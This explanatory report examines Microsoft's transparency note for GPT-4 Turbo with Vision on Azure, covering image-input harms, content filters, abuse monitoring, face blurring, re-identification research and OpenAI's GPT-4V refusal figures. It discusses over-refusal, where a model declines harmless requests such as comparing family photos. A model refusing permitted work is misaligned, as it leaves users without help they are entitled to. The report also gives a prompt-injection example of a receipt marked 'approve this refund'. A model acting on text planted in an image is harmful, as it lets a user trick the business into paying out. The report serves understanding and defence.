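# Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Transparency Note for GPT-4 Turbo with Vision

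## What is the transparency note, and how did image input come into it?

The Transparency Note for Azure OpenAI is a public web page where Microsoft tells business customers how OpenAI's models work, what uses they suit, where they fail and what precautions to take. Azure OpenAI is the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that sells access to those models. From December 2023, its models included GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures as well as text and replies in text.

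OpenAI develops and trains the models in the Azure OpenAI service, while Microsoft hosts them, sets the terms of use and adds its own software. In an FAQ that was online in February 2025, Microsoft promised customers Azure's security "while running the same models as OpenAI". When GPT-4 Turbo with Vision left preview, however, OpenAI's own version could return structured data and call outside programs on any request, while Azure's could not yet do either when the request contained an image, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart* for image chats. Azure also runs each model with content filters, which are separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs for harmful material and can block them, and with software that looks for abuse. In its *GPTV System Card* of September 2023, OpenAI had described how it prepared GPT-4's vision for release. Microsoft wrote its note for the people building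 on Azure OpenAI, who have to understand both the model and the service around it.

### What a transparency note is for

Microsoft publishes transparency notes as part of a wider effort to put its AI principles into practice. Each note starts from the premise that an AI system includes the people who use it, the people it affects and the environment it runs in, as well as the technology. The note is meant to help readers understand how the technology works and which choices by "system owners" change its behaviour. System owners are Microsoft's customers, such as a shop that builds a product search on top of the model. Microsoft suggests that customers consult the note while developing or deploying a system, and share it with the people who will use the system or be affected by it.

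The note is mostly description and advice. A companion page, Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, refers readers to the note for capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, then sets out four stages of work for the customer. First, the customer identifies the harms a system could cause, partly by having testers attack it. Second, the customer measures how often each harm occurs and how severe it is. Third, the customer reduces the harms and measures again. Fourth, the customer operates the system, with a gradual launch, a plan for incidents and a way to roll the system back. A third document, the code of conduct, contains the binding prohibitions.

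### The parts of the note

The April 2026 copy of the note begins with a table showing whether each model handles text, vision or audio, and a short explanation of how the language models work. They predict the most probable next word, append it to the text and repeat. Microsoft also gives a few details about training data, such as that a filtered web crawl made up 60 percent of the weighted data for GPT-3.

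The note then defines key terms. Most are basic, such as token, model weights and fine-tuning, but "ungrounded content", meaning output that is nonfactual or departs from the source material, matters a good deal for images. Microsoft defines a prompt as the text a customer sends to the service. This definition excludes images, which is an early sign that this part of the page concerns text models.

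The note's capabilities section mostly covers prompting. A customer can include many worked examples of a task in the prompt (typically up to 100), just one, or none, and the model can do the task without retraining. Newer material covers reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, and a model that uses screenshots to operate a computer.

In the use cases section, Microsoft lists ten intended uses for text models, including answering questions from a company's own documents, transforming code and summarising call-centre transcripts. Most come with a restriction. For example, a summariser should handle only predefined topics. In the list of considerations that follows, Microsoft calls the models unsuitable for open-ended generation on any topic. It also tells customers to avoid uses where a failure could injure someone or affect a person's access to credit, work,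 housing or healthcare, and adds that meaningful human review can reduce the risk.

The limitations section is organised by type of harm, such as stereotyping or unfair allocation of opportunities, and then by model. It covers language, vision and speech models together, so readers interested only in text will still find several remarks about images.

The section on system performance gives no error rates. Microsoft argues that accuracy is too narrow a measure because two users can disagree about how useful the same output is. It instead defines good performance as an application behaving "as you and your users expect", which includes being harmless, and this leaves all the measuring to the customer. The argument against relying on accuracy is fair for open-ended text but weaker for tasks like reading a number off an invoice, where there is a right answer and Microsoft could have published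 how often the model finds it.

The main body ends with best practices, which are to show the model what kind of output is wanted, keep the application on topic, use trusted data, limit the length of inputs and outputs, and have people review results before publication. A short final section on evaluation refers readers to the companion page.

### GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure

Microsoft announced the model on 15 November 2023. In *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure OpenAI Service*, Feyisetan (2023) described an OpenAI model that could caption an image, describe it in detail, tag it and answer questions about it. One early customer, the grocery company Instacart, was using it to turn handwritten recipes and shopping lists into items a shopper could order. The announcement also described a privacy measure that blurs faces before the system processes a picture.

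The public preview opened a month later, on 14 December, as Feyisetan (2023) announced in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is now available on Azure OpenAI Service!* Every existing Azure OpenAI customer got access, through data centres in four regions, at one cent per thousand tokens of input and three cents per thousand of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). The post included sample instructions for the kind of work Microsoft had in mind. One was to compare a photo of a product with a reference image and report any defect. Another was to act as a car insurance expert and extract the car's make, damage, licence plate and airbag status. The post ended with a list of resources that included the transparency note, so customers had a link to the note from the first day of the preview.

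Four optional add-ons came with the preview, and other Azure software did much of their work:

- Optical character recognition extracted the text in an image and sent it to the model along with the picture and the user's question. Feyisetan recommended it for dense text and for financial documents full of numbers.
- Object grounding identified the main objects in an image and drew outlines around them, to accompany the model's written answer.
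- Video prompts let a customer ask about a video. The software indexed the footage and picked out the frames most relevant to the question, and the model answered from those frames.
- "On your data with images" let a customer add pictures to a searchable collection, which the model could then draw on in a chat.

Microsoft charged for these features separately, for instance $1.50 per thousand transactions for text extraction and five cents per minute to index a video. They make it harder to tell what the model itself could do. If an application misread a figure on an invoice during the preview, the error might have come from OpenAI's model or from Microsoft's text extraction. If it missed an event in a video, the model may never have received the relevant frame.

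Microsoft had expected to replace the preview with a stable release "in the coming weeks", but it took twenty weeks. *Announcing the General Availability of GPT-4 Turbo with Vision* (Feyisetan, 2024) introduced the finished version, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, on 2 May 2024. It replaced three preview models but included none of the four add-ons, so customers who had built on object outlining or video prompts lost those features when they moved to the supported version. Feyisetan wrote that Microsoft was still exploring how to integrate such features into later products.

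The move was slow. Microsoft planned to begin upgrading deployments on 10 June 2024 or later, but that November a Microsoft employee, Ross (2024), asked on the company's question forum what to tell customers of the preview, in *GPT-4 vision-preview vs Azure AI Vision*. Ross had just received an email announcing that support for the preview model would end and recommending Azure AI Vision, an older image-analysis service. The page linked in the email didn't explain how to switch.

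It is unclear exactly when Microsoft retired the finished version. In July 2025 Microsoft gave its retirement date as no earlier than 1 September 2025, sixteen months after the general release, and named GPT-4o as the replacement. Once a model is retired on Azure, any request to it returns an error. By June 2026 the model was missing from both Microsoft's schedule of available models and its list of retired models, so these lists show only that it was retired between September 2025 and June 2026.

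### Which version of the note?

Microsoft overwrites the note as it adds and retires models. It also divides the page into tabs by type of model, so the text readers see depends on which tab they open. Both practices make it hard to find out what Microsoft told customers about image input while GPT-4 Turbo with Vision was on sale.

What follows is based on two dated copies of the note, one from April 2025 on a third-party mirror of Microsoft's documentation and one from April 2026 on Microsoft's own site. Both show the text tab. No copy of the vision tab has been found from any date, and no copy of any tab from 2023 or 2024. There is indirect evidence that a separate tab for images existed. In November 2024, *Diff Insight Report* (2024), an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, recorded a link to the note that ended in "tabs=image". It is unclear from the link whether that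 tab covered reading images, generating them or both.

The missing material probably includes the introduction to the vision models, their capabilities and their intended uses, since the text tab has its own version of each. The limitations section is better preserved, because Microsoft discusses vision there by name. But even that wording dates from 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show what customers read when the preview opened, or in May 2024, when the add-ons disappeared and the product changed.

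Comparing the two copies suggests that Microsoft adds new material to the page promptly. GPT-5.4 has a version date of 5 March 2026, and by April Microsoft had added a warning that this model carries a higher risk of explicit content than its predecessors. Microsoft also changed "content filtering" to "Guardrails" and removed the row for DALL-E, OpenAI's older image generator.

Microsoft is less consistent about removing models from the table. In April 2026 the table still listed GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, seven months after the earliest retirement date Microsoft had given for it. It also listed GPT-4.5, which Microsoft's records show as retired in July 2025, and had a row for GPT-3 and Codex, whose original models were retired in June 2024. A model's presence in the table is therefore not evidence that customers can use it.

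A more consequential error concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a customer's own examples. In a box marked "Important" in both copies, Microsoft states that fine-tuning is available only for text and code models, not vision models. This was already untrue in April 2025. Muralidharan (2024) announced in *Announcing New Fine-Tuning Capabilities with Images on Azure OpenAI Service* on 19 November 2024 that customers could train on up to 50,000 examples containing images, with up to 64 images in each. Azure would first scan the images and leave out any that showed people, faces or CAPTCHAs. Microsoft's change log, *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, lists the feature as generally available that month for GPT-4o, a model that the note's own table marks as having vision.

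The sentence may once have been accurate, and it may have remained so for GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which is not among the fine-tuned models Microsoft listed in July 2025. Microsoft did revise this section between the two copies, expanding the definition of fine-tuning to include two newer training methods and adding a comma to the erroneous sentence. A customer who trusted that sentence would conclude that training on images was impossible. Even one who knew otherwise would find only text examples of fine-tuning risks in the note, such as gender stereotypes in the training data or a model that has only learned about sports.

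The section on evaluation has a similar fault. In the April 2026 copy, its heading offers help with evaluating "natural language and vision models", but the text below gives three steps for running Azure's evaluation tool. Microsoft says elsewhere on the same page that this tool is text-only and can't be used with models that take other kinds of input.

Other pages of the documentation have also lagged. Fourteen months after the preview opened, Microsoft was still answering "No" to the question of whether GPT-4 models accept images. The change log doesn't help readers check the note against the record, because the copy Microsoft had online in May 2026 goes back only to December 2024. It no longer includes the November 2024 entry for fine-tuning with images.

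## What risks of image input does the note name, and what safeguards does it describe?

The note lists nine kinds of harm, and most entries mix text, image reading and image generation. Customers who want GPT-4 Turbo with Vision to read their users' photos have to pick out the few parts that apply to them. The April 2026 copy mentions "GPT-4 vision models" in only three entries (allocation, stereotyping and disinformation), with a sentence or two in each. Those sentences are unchanged from a year earlier.

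### Harms from reading images

The table sets Microsoft's examples beside hypothetical ones that involve reading a picture. It combines Microsoft's last two entries, which both concern false or unreliable answers.

| Harm | Microsoft's example | Hypothetical example with image input |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation | A résumé screener withholds jobs from one gender (text). An image generator copies a known artist's style (generation). | A warehouse has the model log how often each worker on camera rests, then cuts the hours of those who rest most. |
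| Uneven quality | Languages other than English get worse results (text). | A shopper asks in Swahili about a photo of a food label and gets a vaguer answer than an English speaker would. |
| Stereotyping | A translation turns "She is a doctor" into "He is a doctor" (text). A request for "Fatherless children" produces only Black children (generation). | A caption calls a woman in scrubs a nurse and the man beside her, dressed the same way, a doctor. |
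| Demeaning content | An open-ended text generator insults a group of people (text). | A caption mocks the weight of someone in a holiday photo. |
| Over- or underrepresentation | A filter treats the word "gay" as harmful and blocks legitimate requests for pictures (generation). | A tagging tool returns nothing for photos of a Pride march. |
| Offensive content | A picture of planes over New York evokes the September 11 attacks (generation). | The model writes a cheerful caption for a photo of a funeral. |
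| Disinformation | A user creates a fake picture of a political leader committing violence (generation). | A user uploads a doctored photo, and the model writes a news caption that treats it as real. |
| Unreliable or false answers | None. | The model gives an exact figure from a chart too blurred to read. |

On allocation, Microsoft's note warns that people could use vision models to identify "individual behaviors and patterns" in ways that damage someone's life opportunities. None of Microsoft's examples shows a model reading a picture. In the warehouse example, the workers would still lose hours even if the model described every frame correctly, so a more accurate model wouldn't help them.

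The sentence on stereotyping is more useful because it describes how the error arises. The model relies on part of an image to make an assumption that may be false. A customer can test for this, for example by changing one detail of a photo and checking whether the description of the person changes.

Microsoft illustrates the disinformation risk with a fake picture of a politician and adds that vision models could be used "in a similar vein". This is misleading for GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which can't make pictures. Microsoft's next point, that the model may reinforce false information already in the prompt, fits better.

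Microsoft attributes the uneven quality to training mostly on English text and on images with English descriptions. If so, the model may also be worse at recognising a dish or garment that people rarely describe in English, even when an English speaker asks. The preview's text-extraction add-on partly made up for the language gap, since Feyisetan promised that it would read text in more languages, but customers lost that help with the finished version.

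The general list of risks omits malicious instructions in images. Microsoft does tell developers using the separate model that operates a computer to treat screenshots as untrusted because they may contain such instructions. Ordinary photos can contain them too. Someone could write "approve this refund" on a receipt before photographing it, and an application that acts on the model's reading might approve the refund.

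### Uses to avoid or review

The note says to "avoid" uses that could cause injury or change someone's life chances, such as diagnosing patients, prescribing medicine, or deciding on a person's credit, job, insurance or legal status. For healthcare, finance and law in general, it says only to "carefully consider" the use. A hospital could therefore, with some care, have the model read storeroom labels, but shouldn't have it diagnose patients from X-rays.

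Even where the note says "avoid", it allows the use with "meaningful human review", a phrase Microsoft doesn't define. A lender could argue that it is following the advice because its staff approve each decision the model suggests, even if they almost never disagree with the model.

Microsoft's marketing for the preview included a car insurance prompt that came close to a use Microsoft tells customers to avoid in later copies of the note. The prompt has the model extract the damage from a photo, not decide the claim, but an insurer that sets payouts from the extracted damage is putting the model to that use.

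For a time, Microsoft also let customers use the service only for purposes they had selected on a registration form, according to its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* as it stood in July 2024. *Azure Open AI examples*, an undated post on Microsoft's community site, gives an idea of the choices for GPT-4 Turbo with Vision. They included tagging and captioning images, locating objects, answering questions about a picture, and recognising brands and landmarks, with several limits on identifying people. Customers could offer these functions only to their own staff and to outside users who had logged in.

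By June 2026, Microsoft required registration only for certain restricted models and for customers seeking approval to modify the filters or abuse monitoring. Most customers no longer had to declare their intended use, which makes the note's advice more important.

### How the content filters work

Content filters are Microsoft's main technical safeguard. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the process in October 2024:

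1. The customer's application sends a prompt. Classifiers check it for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each as safe, low, medium or high.
2. If a rating reaches the threshold for its category, the service returns an error and no answer.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a reply and the classifiers rate that as well.
4. If the reply reaches a threshold, the service withholds it. When an application displays text as the model produces it, the user may already have seen the beginning.

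If the filters are down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The service reports this in an error message inside the response, so an application that must never show unfiltered text needs to check for that message.

In October 2024, Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* listed a medium default threshold for GPT-4 Turbo's image input in all four categories, for both prompts and replies. The filter blocked medium- and high-severity material and allowed low-severity material. The image generator DALL-E had a low threshold, which is stricter. By June 2026, Microsoft listed a medium threshold for both image input and image generation.

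Under Microsoft's definitions of the levels, also from June 2026, text that displays stereotypes or prejudiced views counts as low-severity hate, so the default filter would probably let a mildly stereotyped caption through. For pictures, the low level includes employment discrimination, such as an interview where candidates with disabilities are passed over. In the note, Microsoft warns about both stereotyping and unfair treatment at work.

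The same default can block legitimate work. Medium-severity violence in pictures includes autopsies, slaughterhouses, and genocide in historical or educational settings, so a museum cataloguing war photographs would have images blocked. Medium-severity hate includes "Nazi flag, confederate flag, and LGBTQIA+ variations and merchandise", which could mean rainbow versions of those two flags or Pride flags in general. If it means Pride flags in general, the filter could itself cause the kind of erasure that the note describes.

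The filter's four categories are hate, sex, violence and self-harm, so it isn't designed to catch wrong answers such as a misread dosage or an invented figure. Azure separately checks for prompts that try to override the model's rules and for requests to identify people, but these checks don't test accuracy either. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers for the four categories in only eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. The shopper who writes in Swahili may therefore get less reliable filtering in addition to a worse answer.

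### From fixed to adjustable filters

During the preview of GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, customers could not turn off or adjust the filters. This was stricter than the policy for text models, where Microsoft had let every customer choose the severity levels since November 2023.

Microsoft made the filters adjustable for the finished version in May 2024. Microsoft's *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters* dates the change to the week of its Build conference, after the model's release on 2 May, so the finished version apparently began with fixed filters too. In a copy of the quickstart that already lists this version, Microsoft still tells customers that they can't turn filtering off. That sentence may date from between the release and the change, or Microsoft may have forgotten to update it.

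Customers could now set a different threshold for each category, and for prompts and replies separately. A children's education company could block even low-severity violence, while the museum could allow everything below high severity. Removing a filter altogether still required Microsoft's approval. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* said that only "managed" customers, who work with a Microsoft account team, could apply, and that it was not possible to become one at the time.

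In the same month, Microsoft let all customers run the filters asynchronously. The application then shows the reply immediately and the filter checks it afterwards, which is faster, but users may see harmful text before the filter flags it. With these options, users can no longer tell how strictly an application is filtered just from knowing that it runs on Azure.

### Abuse monitoring

The filters check one exchange at a time, but Azure also looks for customers who seem to be misusing the service repeatedly. Microsoft describes four steps. First, classifiers flag harmful text and images in prompts and replies. Second, software looks for patterns across a customer's use, such as frequent high-severity content or repeated attempts to get around the model's rules, and scores how likely abuse is. Third, an automated reviewer, which may be another language model, checks a sample of the flagged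 material. Microsoft employees may look at it if the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. Fourth, if the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend customers who do neither, or whose abuse is severe or recurring.

Microsoft added the automated reviewer, which uses language models, in November 2024, partly to allow monitoring without people reading customers' prompts. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, though Microsoft acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate.

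This system is suited to catching someone who keeps submitting violent or sexual images. It is less likely to catch a warehouse that asks the model to count how often a worker sits down, because each request looks harmless and even a thousand of them don't look much worse.

### What is left to the customer

Microsoft's companion page on responsible practice describes four layers of protection: the model, the safety system around it, the application, and what users are told about it. OpenAI trains the model, and Microsoft runs the safety system's filters. The customer builds the other two layers and is also expected to choose a suitable model and check that the filters work for its purpose.

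Much of the note's advice on building an application is about narrowing what it does. Microsoft recommends structuring image inputs as well as prompts, restricting where inputs come from, admitting only logged-in users where appropriate, and limiting how often they can send requests. A grocery app, for instance, could accept photos of shopping lists, return only products from its catalogue, and give a prewritten reply to anything else. A narrow task is also easier to check, because the Azure customer building the app knows what a correct answer looks like.

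The note encourages human review, but Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, in a copy from July 2024, required "meaningful human oversight" as appropriate to the application. To make review easier, the companion page suggests that if tests show a system is weak on numbers, it should highlight the numbers in its answers so that users know to check them.

Testing is the largest job for customers. Microsoft tells them to write many inputs likely to provoke each harm, run them through the system, and count the harmful outputs against a clear definition. They should test by hand first, automate later, and repeat the tests after any change to the filters. For image input, customers have to assemble the pictures themselves, and Azure's evaluation tool handles only text. Even for text, it has no measures for harmful content.

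Changing models also calls for new tests. Microsoft warns that GPT-4o and reasoning models are more likely than earlier models to give a toned-down answer to a sensitive request instead of refusing it, and that customers may therefore need to adjust their filters. This affects anyone who followed Microsoft's recommendation to move from GPT-4 Turbo with Vision to GPT-4o.

The note gives no error rates, so customers begin this work without a baseline. For figures on an earlier version of the model, they have to turn to OpenAI's system card. Microsoft defines good performance partly as meeting the expectations of the customer and its users, which is a poor fit for photographs because the people in them are often neither. In the warehouse, the employer is the customer and the managers are the users, and both could be satisfied with a system that causes workers to lose shifts. The definition also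 includes avoiding harmful outputs, but the employer decides which outputs count as harmful.

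## How does Microsoft limit the identification of people, and where does that fail?

Microsoft tries to stop customers from using image models to identify people in pictures. Azure blurs faces before the model sees them, a default filter covers identifying individuals, and the code of conduct forbids customers from identifying people by their faces. These measures are much weaker against contextual cues, meaning anything in an image other than a face that can reveal who someone is.

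### The 2022 limits on face recognition

The policy grew out of rules for Microsoft's older face products. In June 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before they could use face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person, in Azure's Face API, Computer Vision and Video Indexer. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval. Face detection, which finds a face in an image and can report which way the head is turned or whether the person wears glasses, stayed open to everyone.

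Microsoft also retired features that guessed people's emotions, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It explained that there was no consensus on what an emotion is, and the link between expression and feeling does not hold across situations, regions and demographic groups. Guesses about traits such as gender could also lead to stereotyping or denial of services. Microsoft kept the features for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

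### How face blurring works

GPT-4 Turbo with Vision posed a new problem, because it had no separate face recognition feature that Microsoft could put behind an application form. Any customer could upload a portrait and ask who it was. Microsoft's answer was to change the picture. A Microsoft moderator explained the process in May 2025, in reply to a customer, De Angeli (2025), in *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*:

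1. The customer's application sends an image.
2. Azure's software detects any faces in it.
3. The software blurs those faces.
4. The model receives the altered image and answers from that.

The model never receives the original face, so no prompt can get it to recognise one. This is an advantage over relying on refusals, which users can sometimes get around. But if the software misses a face in the second step, the model will receive it, and the moderator gave no figure for how often that happens. Microsoft also blurred faces in photos that people uploaded to its Bing chatbot, according to ID Tech's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities*.

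When announcing the model, Feyisetan acknowledged that blurring faces can't always prevent identification. The model learned during training to associate certain images with names, and it can use contextual cues as well as faces. Feyisetan's example was a popular athlete wearing a team jersey with a specific number. If the athlete is a basketball player, the model can recognise the team from the colours, read the number, and match both to a player without using the face. If several players have worn that number for the team, the jersey's design may show which season the photo is from.

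Blurring therefore blocks recognition by face, but the model can still identify people from contextual cues. If the person is famous, it can recall the name from its training. Otherwise, the name may be in the picture, for instance on a conference badge. The customer may also have information that identifies the person. The warehouse that logs its workers' breaks could print numbers on their vests and keep a list of who wears which. Blurring the workers' faces wouldn't protect them, because the model would only have to read the numbers.

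### What models can infer without a face

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4V, the closest relative of the model on Azure. They collected photos from Reddit, mostly with no people in them, and labelled what each revealed about the person who posted it, such as age, sex, income, education or location. They dropped the labels that the poster's comments contradicted, which left 554. GPT-4V did best, inferring 77.6 percent of the traits correctly, and 76.4 percent when the image showed no person. In one example, it inferred that the occupant of a dormitory room was probably from Wisconsin because the Green Bay football team's logo was on the wall.

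These are traits rather than names, but several together can greatly narrow down who someone might be. Blurring faces would have made little difference to the results because there were few faces to blur.

A photo's location is especially revealing. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites results from DoxBench, a test in which models work out where users' photos were taken. OpenAI's o3 identified the right metropolitan area 99 percent of the time, using clues such as street layouts and architectural styles. On a subset of photos of people at private homes, o3 had a median error of 1.09 kilometres when it could also search the web and zoom in. Even without an address, an estimate that close could be enough to identify a person for someone who also knows their first name and employer. Microsoft's transparency note lists o3 among the vision models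 on Azure.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, studied how well models connect scattered clues to one individual. They invented 40 people, made ten images and a written profile for each, and gave more than 50 models tasks such as deciding whether different images showed the same person. They report that 60 percent of widely used models could do this kind of reasoning, with up to 80 percent accuracy. Faces were among the clues, so the models would probably do worse with blurred images.

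*Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found evidence that blurring helps. It compared models' answers about original images with their answers about blurred and masked versions. With blurring, 90 percent of answers were in the lowest privacy-risk group, compared with 86 percent with masking. Gender cues were well hidden, but models could still reveal a good deal about where a photo was taken.

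*Contrastive Privacy* (Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine, 2026) evaluated 34 ways of using AI to remove identifying content from images. Its test compares a cleaned image with two versions of a reference picture, one original and one cleaned. If the image is closer to the original reference, some trace of the subject may have survived. The researchers found such traces in every setting they tested. A trace is not an identification, and in one case the software had left a celebrity's face in place. But an experiment with an invented person is directly relevant to blurring. After the researchers trained the comparison model on that person's pictures, it detected traces it had previously missed, and these disappeared only when the researchers also removed the clothing from the images.

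The same researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a cleaned photo of Leonardo DiCaprio and the politician John Kerry. When they asked whether anything in it could identify DiCaprio, the answer was yes, and it cited a red bracelet and the likely location. When they asked whether he could be identified conclusively, the answer was no, though it mentioned several of the same details. When they asked who the two people were, without suggesting a name, the answer was Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson. The remaining cues were more useful for supporting a suspicion than for producing a name, which would still help a stalker who already has someone in mind.

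One remedy is to hide more of the person. *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposal for protecting bystanders from camera glasses, calls for covering the entire visible body, because software can also recognise people by their clothing, body shape, posture and gait. Bissias and colleagues note that the Seattle police already redact clothes and tattoos as well as faces from body-camera footage. On Azure, this would prevent identification in the jersey example, but it would also make the model useless for a clothing shop and leave the street in the background visible.

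### What blurring costs

Blurring also removes information unrelated to identity, such as facial expression. De Angeli sent a picture to GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on Azure and asked what expression the face had. The models described the person's posture and other details instead and, when asked, confirmed that the face was blurry. Through OpenAI's own service, the same two models could describe the expression. Microsoft may have been offering "the same models as OpenAI," as it promised, but Azure customers got different results from them.

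The loss affects harmless tasks, such as choosing the group photo where everyone's eyes are open. It is more serious for blind people who want to know what a sighted person would see. Be My Eyes acknowledged this frustration in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), during a trial of OpenAI's technology.

### What the code of conduct forbids

The code of conduct can cover cases that blurring misses, because it governs what customers do with a model, whatever the model can see. In February 2025, Microsoft replaced several separate codes with one for all its business AI services, and it revised this code that April. The transparency note still referred customers to the unified code in April 2026. As of July 2025, it forbade customers to:

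- identify people, or verify their identity, from their faces, voices or other physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics
- infer sensitive attributes such as gender, race, nationality, religion or specific age
- infer emotions from people's expressions, movements or speech
- track people persistently, or identify them in real time, from any of their personal data without valid consent
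- build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or CCTV.

Microsoft allows some exceptions. Customers it has approved for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring may identify people by face. Anyone may infer a person's age range or hair colour, or whether they are smiling or frowning. In countries with an independent judiciary, police, courts and other public bodies may lawfully infer sensitive information without consent.

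In the May 2024 version of the code of conduct for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft instead made exceptions to the ban on identification for approved uses in media, entertainment and accessibility. That version was confusing because one item allowed these exceptions and the next repeated the ban without them. It also let customers infer "mouth state" and hair colour under one item, but a later section prohibited inferring facial expressions or the presence of hair. That section closely matches the list of features Microsoft retired in 2022, so Microsoft may have carried it over from its older products.

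In 2024, Microsoft banned identification based on "media containing people's faces", which arguably covered the jersey example if the photo showed the athlete's face, even if the model used only the jersey. The later unified code bans identification based on faces or other personal characteristics. A jersey number is neither, so a customer could argue that the code allows naming the athlete. The rule on tracking covers any personal data, but it doesn't clearly apply to someone who asks about a single old photo.

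The table compares what blurring prevents with what the unified code allows, using hypothetical requests.

| Request about a photo | With the face blurred | Under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Name a stranger from the face | Blocked | Forbidden without Microsoft's approval |
| Name an athlete from the jersey number | Possible | Not clearly forbidden |
| Say whether someone is smiling | Blocked | Allowed |
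| Give someone's hair colour | Probably possible | Allowed |
| Guess someone's mood from posture | Possible | Forbidden |
| Guess someone's religion from a necklace | Possible | Generally forbidden |

Azure's blurring is stricter than the code about smiles, while only the code stands in the way of guesses about mood and religion.

### Facial recognition by police

In May 2024, Quartz reported that Microsoft had banned the use of Azure OpenAI for facial recognition "by or for" US police departments. Microsoft also banned law enforcement anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as bodycams and dashcams, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition*, the worldwide rule was the new part, since earlier restrictions had mainly targeted US state and local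 police.

A week before the Quartz report, Axon, which sells body cameras, had launched Draft One, a tool that uses GPT-4 to write police reports from the cameras' audio. Microsoft declined to say why it revised the policy, and it is unclear whether the launch prompted the change. The ban would not have stopped Draft One because the tool uses speech rather than faces.

Microsoft's general ban on identifying people by face applies to police as well. The separate police rules alone don't rule out the uses TechRadar speculated about, in which police outside the US use the service with fixed cameras or analyse footage later at the station. The police rules still matter because, unlike the general ban, they have no exceptions. Under the unified code, a US state or local police department can't use the service for facial recognition even if Microsoft has approved the department for modified filters.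 That rule doesn't mention federal agencies such as the FBI, so they could in principle seek approval, as could a foreign police force with fixed cameras.

### The identification filter and the future of blurring

By June 2026, Microsoft listed "Identification of individuals and inference of sensitive attributes" among the default filter categories for vision models. The category applies to prompts, not replies, and has no severity levels. Microsoft doesn't explain on that page how it works or whether it is the same as face blurring. It might be a classifier that blocks questions such as "Who is this?", or it might be another name for blurring, which also acts on the input. Blurring alone wouldn't stop a user from asking for the athlete's name or the model from including it in a caption. A classifier could block the question, but probably wouldn't help if the user asked only for a caption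 and the model included the name.

It is also unclear whether customers can turn blurring off. The moderator told De Angeli that it "cannot be disabled", but Microsoft's June 2026 page says that "All safety policies are configurable." Both statements could be true if Microsoft doesn't count blurring as a safety policy, or if it changed the rule in the thirteen months between them. The code's exception for approved customers suggests that some can work with unblurred faces, because they couldn't identify anyone from a blurred face. But the code also covers Face API, so the exception may not apply to OpenAI's models.

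The most recent confirmation found that Azure blurs faces is the moderator's reply of May 2025, which concerned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Azure has since added the GPT-5 series, and it is unclear whether it still blurs faces in late 2026. The moderator referred De Angeli to the transparency note for more information, so the note probably described blurring at the time, perhaps on its vision tab. Microsoft doesn't mention blurring on the text tab of the April 2026 copy, but readers wouldn't expect to find it there. Customers can repeat De Angeli's test on each model they use by sending a sharp photo of a face and asking what expression it has and whether it looks blurred.

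## How does the note compare with OpenAI's GPT-4V system card?

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse to identify people in pictures before Microsoft offered GPT-4 Turbo with Vision. The main account of that work is OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, published on 25 September 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, which is GPT-4 with image input, in 2022 and gave the first outside users access in March 2023. It wrote the card to explain how it had prepared the model for general release.

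OpenAI drew on early users' experience, its own tests, and red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. More than a thousand early testers used GPT-4V over three months, and OpenAI analysed a sample of their prompts from July and August 2023. A fifth of these asked for a general explanation or description of an image, including some that asked the model to identify people, with questions like "who is this?"

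### What the refusal figures measure

OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify people in images, state sensitive traits such as their age or race, or draw conclusions about them that neither the image nor the text supports ("ungrounded inferences"). For example, if a user uploads a photo of someone and asks what personality type they have, the model should briefly apologise and decline.

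OpenAI also trained GPT-4V to refuse requests for illicit advice when part of the request is a picture. It replaced key words in harmful text requests with images, such as a knife in place of "kill". This prepared the model for requests in which the words and the picture each look harmless alone.

The card gives four main results:

- The model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify people. The test photos showed celebrities, members of Congress and, to represent less public people, employees.
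- It identified people correctly 0 percent of the time.
- It refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice.
- It refused 100 percent of requests for ungrounded inferences.

OpenAI wrote that it could "steer" the accuracy to 0 percent, which suggests that the model could still recognise faces but was trained not to. The model may also have given wrong names in the small share of cases where it didn't refuse. ID Tech reported that GPT-4's image analysis had once misidentified a famous technology executive, and a similar mistake could do more harm to someone less well known.

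OpenAI chose the requests and ran these tests itself, and it didn't state how many requests each percentage was based on. A perfect score on 50 requests would be much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 5,000.

A refusal rate also doesn't show how many harmless requests the model refuses, and OpenAI gave no figure for this. A useless model that declined to discuss any picture would score 100 percent on every refusal test. Some of the refusals OpenAI wanted would also frustrate innocent users. For instance, the model was supposed to decline to say whether two pictures showed the same person, which someone might ask while sorting old family photos.

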